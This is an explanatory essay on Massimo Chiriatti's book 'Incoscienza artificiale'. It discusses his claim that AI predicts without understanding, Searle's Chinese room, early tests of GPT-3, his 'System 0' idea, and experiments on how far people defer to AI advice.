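# Massimo Chiriatti's "Incoscienza artificiale": the argument that machines predict without awareness

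## What is "Incoscienza artificiale", and who wrote it?

*Incoscienza artificiale. Come fanno le macchine a prevedere per noi* ("Artificial unconsciousness: how machines predict for us") is a book about artificial intelligence for general readers by the Italian technologist Massimo Chiriatti. Luiss University Press published it in 2021. Chiriatti argues that AI systems predict without any awareness of what they are doing, and that people put their own judgement at risk when they let such systems decide.

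The publisher's description of *Incoscienza artificiale* credits the preface to Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who works on the ethics of digital technology, and the afterword to Vincenzo Paglia, a Catholic archbishop. In 2021 Paglia was President of the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics and, more recently, with technology. The Academy had signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics the year before with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister, as Vatican News reported in *PAV marks first anniversary of “Rome Call AI” document* (2021). Chiriatti worked for IBM around that time, which may or may not explain why Paglia wrote the afterword. Floridi had just written a paper with Chiriatti, so his preface is not an independent assessment of the book.

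Three short texts give the public account of what the book contains. The publisher's description is a single paragraph with no chapter list. *Slow, Fast, and Lightning-Fast Thinking* (2025), from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, gives a fuller summary, including the book's closing proposals. Chiriatti covers the same ground in *Artificial unconsciousness*, an undated English essay for the research centre of the translation company Translated. The essay is a separate text, so its sentences are not quotations from the book, but it overlaps closely with the other two accounts. The publisher's description opens with a correction to readers who picture AI as a machine able to decide for them, and Chiriatti makes nearly the same correction in the essay. FBK's list of the book's closing proposals includes international research centres, more investment and policies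 to attract foreign talent, all of which also appear in the essay's last pages. The essay is therefore a good guide to Chiriatti's views, but a weaker guide to how the book argues for them.

### The author

Chiriatti was chief technology officer for blockchain and digital currencies at IBM Italia, according to the listing for *GPT‐3* (2021), which he and Floridi wrote in November 2020. In October 2021, the year the book came out, he joined the computer maker Lenovo as chief technology and innovation officer of its Infrastructure Solutions Group in Italy, according to *Massimo Chiriatti*, his contributor profile at UNLEASH. In a curriculum vitae dated January 2024, he gives his occupation as *tecnologo* (technologist) and lists adjunct teaching at Luiss, where he taught the ethics of AI to master's students in data science and management, and at the Università Cattolica.

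Chiriatti (2019) had already written about algorithms in *#Humanless*, subtitled "The selfish algorithm" and published by Hoepli in Milan, which dealt mainly with work and workers. In its Italian summary, Hoepli says that whenever people have to do something, they have already seen it through a piece of software, an idea that anticipates the later book. Hoepli also asks where to find the algorithms' *bugiardino*, the leaflet of doses and side effects that comes in a box of medicine. The book is fairly optimistic, starting from the premise that investment in technology and training has always brought progress and jobs. By 2021 Chiriatti's main concern had moved from employment to judgement.

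Chiriatti writes as someone from the industry, not as an academic philosopher. His essay quotes Orwell, Joyce, a physicist, a jurist and a linguist, and its bibliography has seven entries, one of them a newspaper article. He states a position and illustrates it, but seldom addresses the objections that a referee at a philosophy journal would raise. He brings a view of how large companies actually buy and use these systems, and the publisher advertises the book on that basis, as the work of a scholar's mind and an insider's eye. Readers may want to keep in mind that his employers have sold computing equipment and services, although a warning against trusting machines with decisions seems unlikely to help sales.

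### The title

In everyday Italian, *incoscienza* can mean the absence of consciousness, as in a patient under anaesthetic, or recklessness, as in a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and is called an *incosciente*. The English "unconsciousness" has only the first meaning. The title will also remind Italian readers of *intelligenza artificiale*.

Chiriatti applies the phrase to the machine. He writes in the essay that if people managed to move their biological and cultural inheritance onto a more powerful technical platform, the result would lack human ethics and intelligence, and "it will be an artificial unconsciousness". FBK similarly explains the term as AI's inability to grasp cause and effect or the significance of the data it processes, including the texts it produces, and neither explanation includes recklessness.

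There is no direct evidence that Chiriatti intends the second meaning, only some hints. In its description, the publisher calls on people to guide AI with *consapevolezza*, awareness, which is close to the opposite of *incoscienza* in both senses. In the essay, Chiriatti asks whether people are aware that they are handing over mental functions to "an unconscious machine". He answers that they are, and that they have been doing something similar since they first traced symbols in sand, which rather weakens the hint. But he also warns that people often obey their own automatic impulses, and that *Homo sapiens* may end up at the mercy of AI. A person who delegates to an unaware machine without a second thought is *incosciente* in the ordinary Italian sense, so an Italian reader could hardly miss the second meaning, whether or not Chiriatti intended it.

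Il Sussidiario, an Italian online newspaper, has since used "incoscienza artificiale" for the condition of people whom technology influences without their noticing. Chiriatti's definition instead attributes the unconsciousness to the machine.

### The thesis and its terms

Chiriatti's argument has three steps. First, machines predict by computing what is likely to come next from records of the past. Second, they do not know what they are doing, because they do not understand what the data are about and are not aware of themselves or their surroundings. Third, decisions must therefore remain with people. Chiriatti ends the essay on a similar point, remarking that "it is decisions, not predictions, that have consequences".

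The third step does not follow from the second alone. A pocket calculator understands nothing about arithmetic, yet people are happy to leave sums to it. Chiriatti connects the two steps with a claim about values. Choosing what to do requires a goal, goals depend on values, and he holds that people, not technology, should determine those values.

A "model", in the technical sense used here, is a set of numerical rules that a program extracts from examples. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans to customers with similar incomes and debts, and 80 of those customers failed to repay. A training program works through many such records and adjusts the numbers in the model until its outputs fit what happened. When a new applicant has the same profile, the model gives a risk of about 8 per cent, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that applicant.

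In the essay, Chiriatti distinguishes automatic tools, which apply rules that people have entered, from autonomous ones, which apply rules learned from data. The publisher's description of machines as mere executors of human instructions fits the first kind, such as a payroll program, but is a little misleading about the second. Chiriatti points out that no line of code in an autonomous tool shows where a result came from. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily explain why it produced a given result.

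A language model is a model of this kind for text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. After "the cat sat on the", it gives "mat" a high probability and "parliament" a tiny one. The program selects a word, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again, repeating this several hundred times to produce a page of prose.

Prediction and decision are easy to confuse because software so often delivers them together. If the bank earns €600 when the applicant with the 8 per cent risk repays and loses €5,000 when they default, such a loan brings in an average of 0.92 × 600 − 0.08 × 5,000 = €152, and the bank has a reason to lend. If a default would cost €8,000, the average is −€88 and the bank has a reason to refuse, even though the prediction is the same. A bank that also wanted to help first-time borrowers might lend anyway. A computer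 can calculate these averages too, once somebody has supplied the figures and said what they are for. Chiriatti draws his line there, writing that AI has no goal of its own and that people set it.

Understanding means grasping what words or data are about. A clerk who knows no Finnish can sort Finnish letters into the right trays by matching the shapes of the words in the heading to a list, without any idea which letters are complaints. Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that creature or system. A person who touches a hot pan feels pain, while a thermometer in the pan only registers 90 degrees. A newborn baby presumably feels a good deal but understands no words, so consciousness can exist without understanding.

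In *IA e coscienza* (2025), FBK's Paolo Traverso makes a related distinction between intelligence, which he takes as knowing how to do things, and consciousness. Chiriatti is less careful about such boundaries. To explain why AI lacks consciousness, he uses in the essay a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle about whether a computer understands Chinese. Readers therefore have to check at each point whether he is denying that machines understand or that they are conscious.

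The last pair of terms comes from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless thinking, such as recognising a familiar face or seeing that one object is farther away than another. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring, and people need it for a long calculation or for parking in a tight space. System 2 usually accepts the impressions System 1 supplies with little scrutiny, and they then become beliefs. It takes over fully only when the quick answer fails. This saves effort and usually works, but the errors of System 1 are systematic, meaning that people make the same mistakes in the same circumstances.

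Kahneman adds that people identify with System 2, the part that reasons and chooses, although System 1 is behind most of their decisions. This matters to Chiriatti because of the framing effect, in which the way a fact is presented changes people's choices. Patients may feel differently about an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. If System 1 is so sensitive to presentation, whatever presents the facts has a great deal of influence, and increasingly that is software. Chiriatti calls this layer of software System 0.

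### AI in 2021

When the book appeared, most people encountered AI as a feature of another product, such as route planning on a map, film recommendations, or a voice assistant like Siri or Alexa. The technology behind today's chatbots already existed. The magazine Quaderni d'Altri Tempi dates the start of the current boom to 2017, when Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced a new design for programs that process language. OpenAI used that design for GPT-3, released in 2020. GPT-3 could produce fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, but it also made things up and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Its users were mainly developers and researchers.

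AI had a mixed record at prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold had recently begun to predict the shapes of proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods. Other projects had been expensive disappointments, and Viale (2021) discussed two of them with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that December in *La Lettura*, the cultural weekly of the *Corriere della Sera*. Google Flu Trends, which was designed to predict influenza outbreaks, produced some early forecasts and then failed repeatedly, starting with swine flu. IBM promoted its Watson system for diagnosing and treating cancer on the strength of its victories in a television quiz. According to Viale's summary, Gigerenzer thought that people overrate AI's ability to predict unstable phenomena.

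Chiriatti was in a good position to know both sides of this record because he had worked at IBM and had put questions to GPT-3 with Floridi. They concluded that seeing the first signs of a general artificial intelligence in GPT-3 was "uninformed science fiction". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the year after the book came out, so few of the book's first readers had typed a question to a language model.

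## Why does Chiriatti say that machines predict without understanding?

Chiriatti argues that machines predict without understanding because a model handles only symbols, while meaning comes from experience that people share, most of which they have never written down. The steps of this argument are scattered through the essay, some of them in other people's words, and the reader has to put them in order.

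### From symbols to meaning

Chiriatti's argument starts with a warning not to mistake the rules that a model extracts from its data for intelligence. He is also suspicious of the word "learning". When people learn a language, their brains change permanently and the symbols acquire meaning, but he sees no sign that symbols acquire meaning for a machine. This is a fair description of training, but it proves little, because a rule that nobody can explain might still amount to understanding. Chiriatti himself calls the human brain "the first, true black box", and he does not conclude from this that people lack understanding.

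Chiriatti then argues that the machine "transduces", meaning that it turns one set of symbols into another without using their meaning. On this account, a translation program that turns *il cane abbaia* into "the dog barks" matches one pattern to another without any understanding of what a dog is.

The program lacks semantics, which Chiriatti defines as the shared experience that underlies language and that people leave implicit. He borrows the linguist Tullio De Mauro's image of words as "tangential to things", touching them lightly at points that each society settles creatively. Semantics also includes common sense, such as the feel of heat and cold and a rough idea of how people behave. Chiriatti thinks that nobody stores such knowledge, because doing so is neither possible nor worth the trouble, and that machines therefore cannot build a model of it. His example is a self-driving car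 that mistakes a snowman at the side of the road for a person.

Most of the argument depends on this step, which is partly a factual claim. People have written down much common sense without meaning to. A story in which a child cries because the snowman has melted contains information about snow, warmth and children. It is hard to know without trying how much unwritten common sense a program can recover from written text. Cameras and microphones also supply data that nobody had to write down.

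Chiriatti supports his claim that more computing power will not help machines understand by quoting Guido Vetere, who teaches philosophy at Marconi University in Rome. Vetere objected to the popular idea that if machines succeed slightly at something today, greater power will make them succeed entirely tomorrow. He wrote that there is "a quantum leap called semantics" between recognising words and comprehending sentences. But he said only that extra calculation brings no extra comprehension until somebody traces comprehension back to a calculation, which leaves open whether that can be done. Chiriatti goes further and says that meaning cannot be reduced to formal operations at all. Vetere's article also dates from January 2017, a few months before Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models.

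Chiriatti also states that "consciousness is incomputable", but gives no argument for this. Strictly speaking, a problem is uncomputable when no program could solve every case of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the physicist Roger Penrose has defended something close to this strict claim about consciousness, partly on the basis of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness proof, and the philosopher David Chalmers and others have replied to him. Chiriatti probably means something looser, that no amount of calculation produces an experience.

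In *Pensieri lenti, veloci e velocissimi* (2025), the Italian version of FBK Magazine's summary of the book, Greta Sofia Lampis describes understanding causal links, as opposed to numerical relations, as a purely human ability. For example, a hospital's records may show that patients on oxygen die more often than other patients. A model can correctly treat oxygen as a warning sign, because doctors give it to the sickest people, but a manager who withheld oxygen because of the same figures would kill patients. Lampis's distinction is sound for a model that has only records of what happened. It is less secure for a language model, whose training text is full of explanations of why doctors give oxygen, or for software that can run experiments. "Purely human" seems too strong without a test of such systems.

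### The Chinese room

Chiriatti relies on a thought experiment from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to argue that handling symbols falls short of understanding, which the points so far don't show. Searle's target was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer, using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers held that it literally understood the story.

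Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He has a rulebook in English for matching Chinese characters purely by shape. People outside pass in more characters, he looks up which ones to pass back, and with practice his replies become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does not know that the papers contain a story, questions and answers. He has the program, which is all the computer has, and still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running the program does not give the computer any understanding either.

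The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system may understand what the man does not. The man is one component of that system, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still would not know which squiggle meant hamburger. Searle adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for a mind, the stomach might count as one, since on some descriptions it processes information too.

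The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Everyone agrees that the man in the room knows no Chinese, he wrote, but the process the man carries out may know it, provided that it meets certain other conditions for understanding. The philosopher David Cole later made the point more concrete. If somebody asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not be about Searle, the man inside. His height, memories and opinions play no part in them, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about whoever or whatever is answering. This looks like a gap in Searle's argument, but it shows only that he has not ruled out understanding, and gives no reason to think there is any.

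Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means, but they argue that a computer with a camera, arms and legs could learn the word roughly as a child does, by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle answers that this concedes his main claim, that symbols alone are not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, receiving the camera's signals as more symbols and sending out symbols, some of which move the robot's arms. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols come from a camera or that the outgoing ones move anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection between a symbol and a thing, and that other kinds might work.

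The robot reply is a bigger problem for Chiriatti's argument than for Searle's. If meaning depends on shared experience, a robot that spent years among people might acquire some of that experience, and Chiriatti would need a reason to say that it did not count. Searle has a reason, because he thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, but Chiriatti never addresses the question.

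He also leaves out critics who thought the room was the wrong kind of machine. He cites a popular version of Searle's argument from 1990, which *Scientific American* printed with a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. They agreed that the room understood nothing, but they described the brain as a network that transforms patterns, unlike Schank's rule-based program. They also noted that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does. They compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic.

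A language model is much closer to the Churchlands' network than to Schank's program. It is also far too big for a person to run by hand in Searle's room. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and producing one word or piece of a word takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. A person doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need about 5,500 years. Searle would reply that size changes nothing, because whatever formal principles the engineers choose, a person could in theory follow them and still not understand. That may be right, but few people can have reliable intuitions about whether there would be understanding in a room like that.

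Even if Searle is right, his conclusion is narrower than Chiriatti's. Searle answers "obviously, yes" when asked whether a machine could think, because he considers people to be such machines, and he allows that an artificial one might think too if it reproduced what brains do. He denies only that running a program is enough. Chiriatti also credits him with the view that AI cannot be intelligent unless it is conscious, but Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding. He restated it in terms of consciousness much later, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support that version.

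### Three tests of GPT-3

In 2020 Chiriatti had the chance to try these ideas on a real system. The paper he wrote with Floridi begins with the example of a mowed lawn. Nobody can tell for certain from the grass whether a person or a robot mower cut it. Floridi and Chiriatti call a question "irreversible" if its answer doesn't reveal who or what produced it, and "reversible" if it does. They count sums, yes-or-no questions and factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, as irreversible. They thought questions that require understanding meaning and context were still reversible at the time, but accepted that this might change.

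They then ran three tests. For the mathematical test, they asked GPT-3 to solve x + 4 = 10, and it correctly produced 6. For x + 40000 = 100000, it produced 50000 instead of 60000. For the semantic test, they asked "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?", and GPT-3 produced a short dialogue in which a man tells a boy that the answer is ten and that there are also ten inches in a yard. For the ethical test, they asked what it thought about black people. The output read like an interview with a man who says he has no problem with black people but does not want to be around them, and who sees nothing wrong with using racial slurs.

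Floridi and Chiriatti concluded that GPT-3 was an extraordinary piece of technology, but about as intelligent and conscious as an old typewriter. They held that failing their tests ruled out intelligence, yet they also wrote that GPT-3 was not designed to pass them and that passing would not have shown intelligence anyway. This makes it a little hard to see what the tests add. The paper's more durable idea is that engineers are separating the ability to solve problems from any need for intelligence. If so, machines could become far more capable without anyone learning whether they understand.

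C. J. Blunt examined the tests in *Imitating Imitation* (2021) and found problems with all three. The shoe prompt ended with a stray closing quotation mark. On the web, such a mark usually ends a line of dialogue, so GPT-3 continued the story, as its training had prepared it to do. When Blunt gave the same question to the older and much smaller GPT-2, laid out as a question with a space for the answer, it produced "One" and attributed this to the journalist H. L. Mencken. The question is also less simple than it looks, since Blunt's cat can get all four feet into one shoe. In the ethical test, GPT-3 had reported a racist man's opinions rather than presenting them as its own. Blunt still shared the worry that such systems reproduce people's prejudices. GPT-3 had answered "three" to the nonsense question of how many bonks are in a quoit, and Blunt agreed that it would fail a Turing test, in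 which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

Blunt drew the opposite conclusion from the mathematics result, using figures from OpenAI's own researchers. GPT-3 got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions and 94.2 per cent of three-digit subtractions right, but only about 10 per cent of five-digit additions. A smaller version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about 10 per cent of three-digit sums right. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, far too many for the answers all to have been in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI's researchers searched that text for 2,000 subtraction problems and found only two with answers. So GPT-3 seems to have picked up a limited method for arithmetic that nobody taught it, and Floridi and Chiriatti had tested it just beyond the point where the method stopped working.

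Later critics replaced the division into reversible and irreversible questions with a matter of degree. If a person and a machine are equally likely to be answering, the chance that a given answer came from the person is

P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) ÷ [P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)].

Suppose that 90 per cent of people and 30 per cent of GPT-3's attempts answer "one" to the shoe question. An answer of "one" then makes it 75 per cent likely that a person is replying. If 1 per cent of people and 10 per cent of attempts answer "ten", that answer makes it only about 9 per cent likely. On this measure a sum can be very revealing, although Floridi and Chiriatti had classed sums as irreversible even when the answer was wrong. Most adults can take 40,000 from 100,000, so an answer of 50,000 suggests a machine. Obscure trivia can be revealing for the opposite reason, because a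 machine can answer questions that most people can't.

The same critics disputed the claim that GPT-3 had only syntax. To predict text well, a program has to store the regularities of language in compressed form, and many of those regularities concern meaning, such as which Italian word goes with which English one. The critics thought GPT-3's real weakness was truth, because its training rewarded plausible text. For example, it said the British politician John Prescott was born in Hull, where he had studied and which he later represented in Parliament, but he was born in Prestatyn. The mistake reflects a real link between Prescott and Hull, which a typewriter has no way of storing. This account explains the evidence of 2020 better than Floridi and Chiriatti's does, whatever one thinks about understanding in the full sense.

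### Intelligence and instructions

Chiriatti's definition of intelligence does not help his case. Near the start of the essay, he denies that Alexa and Siri are truly intelligent because they cannot understand the words they use. He then defines intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex objectives", which does not require understanding. A program that predicts the shape of a protein accomplishes a complex objective whether or not it understands anything.

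Chiriatti might reply that the objective has to be the machine's own, since he holds that people set AI's goals. But his definition of intelligence does not require that, and an engineer who works towards an employer's goals is no less intelligent for it. The simplest solution would be for him to accept that machines are intelligent by his definition but say that they do not understand. This would hardly weaken his case for leaving decisions to people, because that case rests on values.

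By calling machines mere executors, the publisher blurs the difference between rules that people enter and rules that a model learns. That difference also matters for the Chinese room. Searle says that any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of its programmers and users. This is easy to accept for Schank's program, because a programmer typed in its facts about restaurants. No programmer typed in a language model's knowledge of restaurants, so the meaning of its symbols would have to come from the users or from the millions of people who wrote the training text.

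### Ability, understanding and consciousness since 2020

Six years after GPT-3 got x + 40000 = 100000 wrong, AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August 2026 and took about 11 days. Dozens of agents running on a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, produced 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way and used 29,500 of them. Anthropic reports that the only human mathematical guidance was occasional high-level instructions about what to do next.

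The agents followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995 rather than discovering one themselves. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what computers can now check. Anthropic itself contrasts the project with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. The agents also had help that GPT-3 lacked. In early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Lean could also reject any step that failed, whereas GPT-3 had to produce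 its answer in one go.

Even so, this counts as accomplishing a complex objective. The story that Vetere mocked in 2017, in which machines with slight successes go on to enormous ones, has turned out to be largely right about ability, at least in mathematics. Chiriatti's remark that AI "remains far from human intelligence" is no longer true of this kind of work, by his own definition of intelligence.

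The correctness of the proof does not settle whether the agents understood the theorem. Mathematicians trust Lean's verdict, yet Lean only checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, without any understanding of numbers. Writing the proof took more than checking it, since the agents had to define concepts and choose which theorems to attempt. Some philosophers would call that understanding, while Searle would call it a larger rulebook. Chiriatti's appeal to unwritten experience also has the least force in mathematics, because people can understand prime numbers without any sensory experience of them. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence that a machine understands things people know through their senses, such as hamburgers.

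Better evidence would come from inside the models. The philosopher Georges Rey, defending the theory that the mind is a kind of computation, argued that under this theory, having a mind depends on how a system gets its results as well as what they are. A program that looks up stored replies would not qualify, but one that represents how things are, and uses those representations to draw conclusions and make decisions, might. The arithmetic results for GPT-3 are a little evidence of this kind, since a table of remembered answers could not have produced them. They count against the typewriter comparison, but they fall far short of showing that a model knows what it is talking about.

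The proof has even less bearing on consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that someone could consistently believe a program understands language without being conscious. Conversation is weak evidence of consciousness, because a model trained on human writing will talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any. Inferring that a system feels nothing because it is only a program also has problems. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond identically. The person would go on talking as before, but Pylyshyn suggested that, if Searle is right, the words would at some point stop meaning anything without listeners noticing.

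## What does the book say goes wrong when people let machines decide?

Chiriatti argues in the book that the software he calls System 0 now shapes people's choices before they begin to think about them. His English essay explains the idea in more detail than the summaries of the book do.

### System 0

Chiriatti defines System 0 as any software that stands between people and reality and shows them a particular version of it. The software learns from data by classifying and predicting, and it suggests decisions. He says it lacks the instinct of System 1, the reasoning of System 2 and any awareness of itself or its context. He concedes that adding a system to Kahneman's two may look like "a literary gimmick", but he thinks that without System 0 the model no longer describes how people choose.

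Suppose a woman is looking for a flat to rent in a city that has 400 within her budget (the example is not Chiriatti's). A website predicts which ones she is likely to click on and puts 20 of them on the first page. Her System 1 reacts to those 20, and she instantly likes one with a sunny kitchen. Her System 2 then compares the rent, commute and lease for her three favourites. Her reasoning may be faultless, but it covers only three of the 400 flats. She could look at the later pages, but nothing on the first page gives her a reason to.

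An estate agent also chooses which flats to show. Chiriatti's essay suggests that software differs by adjusting to each person's reactions and changing its approach until it gets a result, with nobody supervising it at that moment. A good agent adjusts too, but only for a few clients at a time. Chiriatti writes that the machine will "understand" whether it has convinced someone, which is an odd word choice because he denies that machines understand anything.

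According to FBK Magazine, System 0 gives people powers of calculation they could not otherwise have, but it becomes dangerous when they get used to leaving decisions to the algorithm.

### Four dangers

Chiriatti writes that people "live in the space of choices". He argues that if a machine offers them a reduced and arbitrary version of the possibilities, they no longer make a real choice of values. The arbitrariness is more of a problem than the reduction. Someone looking for a flat cannot visit 400 of them, and a website that hid only the damp ones would be helpful. The harm comes when the website filters by a criterion that users do not share and cannot see, such as how much each landlord has paid for a better position.

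Past data can also carry old prejudices into new decisions. Chiriatti describes large data sets as the sediment of years of distortion. A bank that has long refused applicants from one district has few records of people there repaying a loan, so a model trained on those records is unlikely to learn that they are good customers. Chiriatti wants people to document how a system works and what data it learns from before anyone uses it.

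Chiriatti also warns against treating a black box's output as a reason. People deceive themselves, he says, if they think an AI can explain "how it decided". If a loan officer tells an applicant only that the computer gave her a high risk score, she still doesn't know whether the problem was her income, her address or a typing error. A language model will write an explanation on request, but that text is also a prediction and may not match the calculation behind the score.

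Chiriatti also rejects the black box as an excuse for designers. He writes that technical complexity should not free people from responsibility when they build a system that "makes decisions for the community". That phrase is in tension with his view that machines make no real decisions, but the view supports his argument about responsibility. If the machine decided nothing, some person or company did and can be held responsible.

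### One prediction, two decisions

As the earlier bank example showed, the same prediction can support different decisions. A second invented example, also not from the book, finds the exact risk at which lending stops paying. A model predicts a 12 per cent chance that an applicant will default. The lender earns 100 if she repays and loses 900 if she defaults. Lending breaks even at the probability p where the expected gain equals the expected loss:

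(1 − p) × 100 = p × 900, so p = 100 ÷ (100 + 900) = 10 per cent.

The applicant's 12 per cent risk is above the break-even point of 10 per cent, so the lender would lose 20 on average (0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 900) and refuses. If a default cost only 400, perhaps because the lender could sell her car to recover some of the money, the break-even point would rise to 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 20 per cent. The lender could then expect to gain 40, and she would get the loan. Neither calculation includes the harm a refusal would do to the applicant, although a public lender might want to count it.

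Software often displays "refuse" instead of "12 per cent". An officer who sees only "refuse" cannot tell that the decision depends on a loss of 900, or that somebody at head office or the software company chose that figure.

### Do people accept what the machine says?

Chiriatti's fear assumes that people tend to accept what the software offers, but his essay cites no experiments on this. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, have since run three. They used seven questions in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

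Participants could consult ChatGPT or ignore it. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people could use ChatGPT and 121 worked alone. In the second, some people had a 30-second limit. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right.

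| Experiment | Participants | Condition | Wrong AI answers followed, when people consulted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359 | No time limit | 79.8% |
| 2 | 485 | No time limit | 74.6% |
| 2 | | 30 seconds per question | 72.3% |
| 3 | 450 | No reward or feedback | 80.0% |
| 3 | | Reward and feedback | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. The rates are high, but they only include people who opened the chat. In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on only 53 per cent of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed it on about 42 per cent of all such questions. People with access to the AI were also more confident than those working alone (77 per cent against 65 per cent), although about half of its answers were wrong.

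The same experiment provides the best case for taking the AI's advice. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. With the AI available, they got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. The AI was right half the time, and it raised the average score to about 51 per cent. If people kept using it the same way, an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time would bring them to about 69 per cent, and it would have to be wrong almost two-thirds of the time before they did better without it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the machine is statistically better.

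*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that when an AI system outperforms human experts, its output should count as one reason among others and should not replace the person's own judgement. That seems right for a doctor who has the patient in the room and may have information the model lacks, but it is less useful to someone who has no other evidence.

In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) object to Shaw and Nave, arguing that "cognitive surrender" is a new name for ordinary deference. Patients accept a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and a confident human adviser in place of the chatbot would probably have produced much the same results. Chiriatti and his colleagues have a rival theory to defend, but their objection is fair, since Shaw and Nave had no human advisers for comparison.

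Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their fourth experiment, 263 people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an unnamed adviser, which was either GPT-5 or another participant. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 65 per cent. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent.

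This counts against the idea that any adviser would have the same effect, but the human advisers were members of the public, not doctors, and they had to defend an assigned answer, which on 48 per cent of questions contradicted their own. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. Participants who mistook a human adviser for an AI were no more likely to agree with it, so the label "AI" probably explains little of the difference. People may defer to whoever argues fluently and at length. If so, the objection is right about the psychology, but the scale of the problem is still new, because an AI can argue that way on almost any subject.

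Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat window, whereas System 0 works without anyone asking. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, come closer to what Chiriatti describes. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that their AI almost always got wrong, so the results show how bad advice affects people but not how often they get it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without it, people declined to answer 35 per cent of the time, and with it 1 per cent. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, the figures were 39 and 7 per cent. In an earlier experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence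 from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

Vicente and Matute (2023) had already found, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, that the influence can also continue after people stop using the machine. They asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark cells or more light ones. Some participants also saw a label, supposedly from an AI, that was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten with the same mix of colours, 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the labels misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten images, compared with 0.7 for the others.

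The second experiment, with 199 people, added a phase without labels. With the labels, the assisted group got 35 per cent of the difficult images wrong, against 6 per cent for the unassisted group. After the labels were removed, the error rates were 18 and 5 per cent. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate among those who began with the labels fell only from 37 to 33 per cent when the labels were removed. About four in five participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

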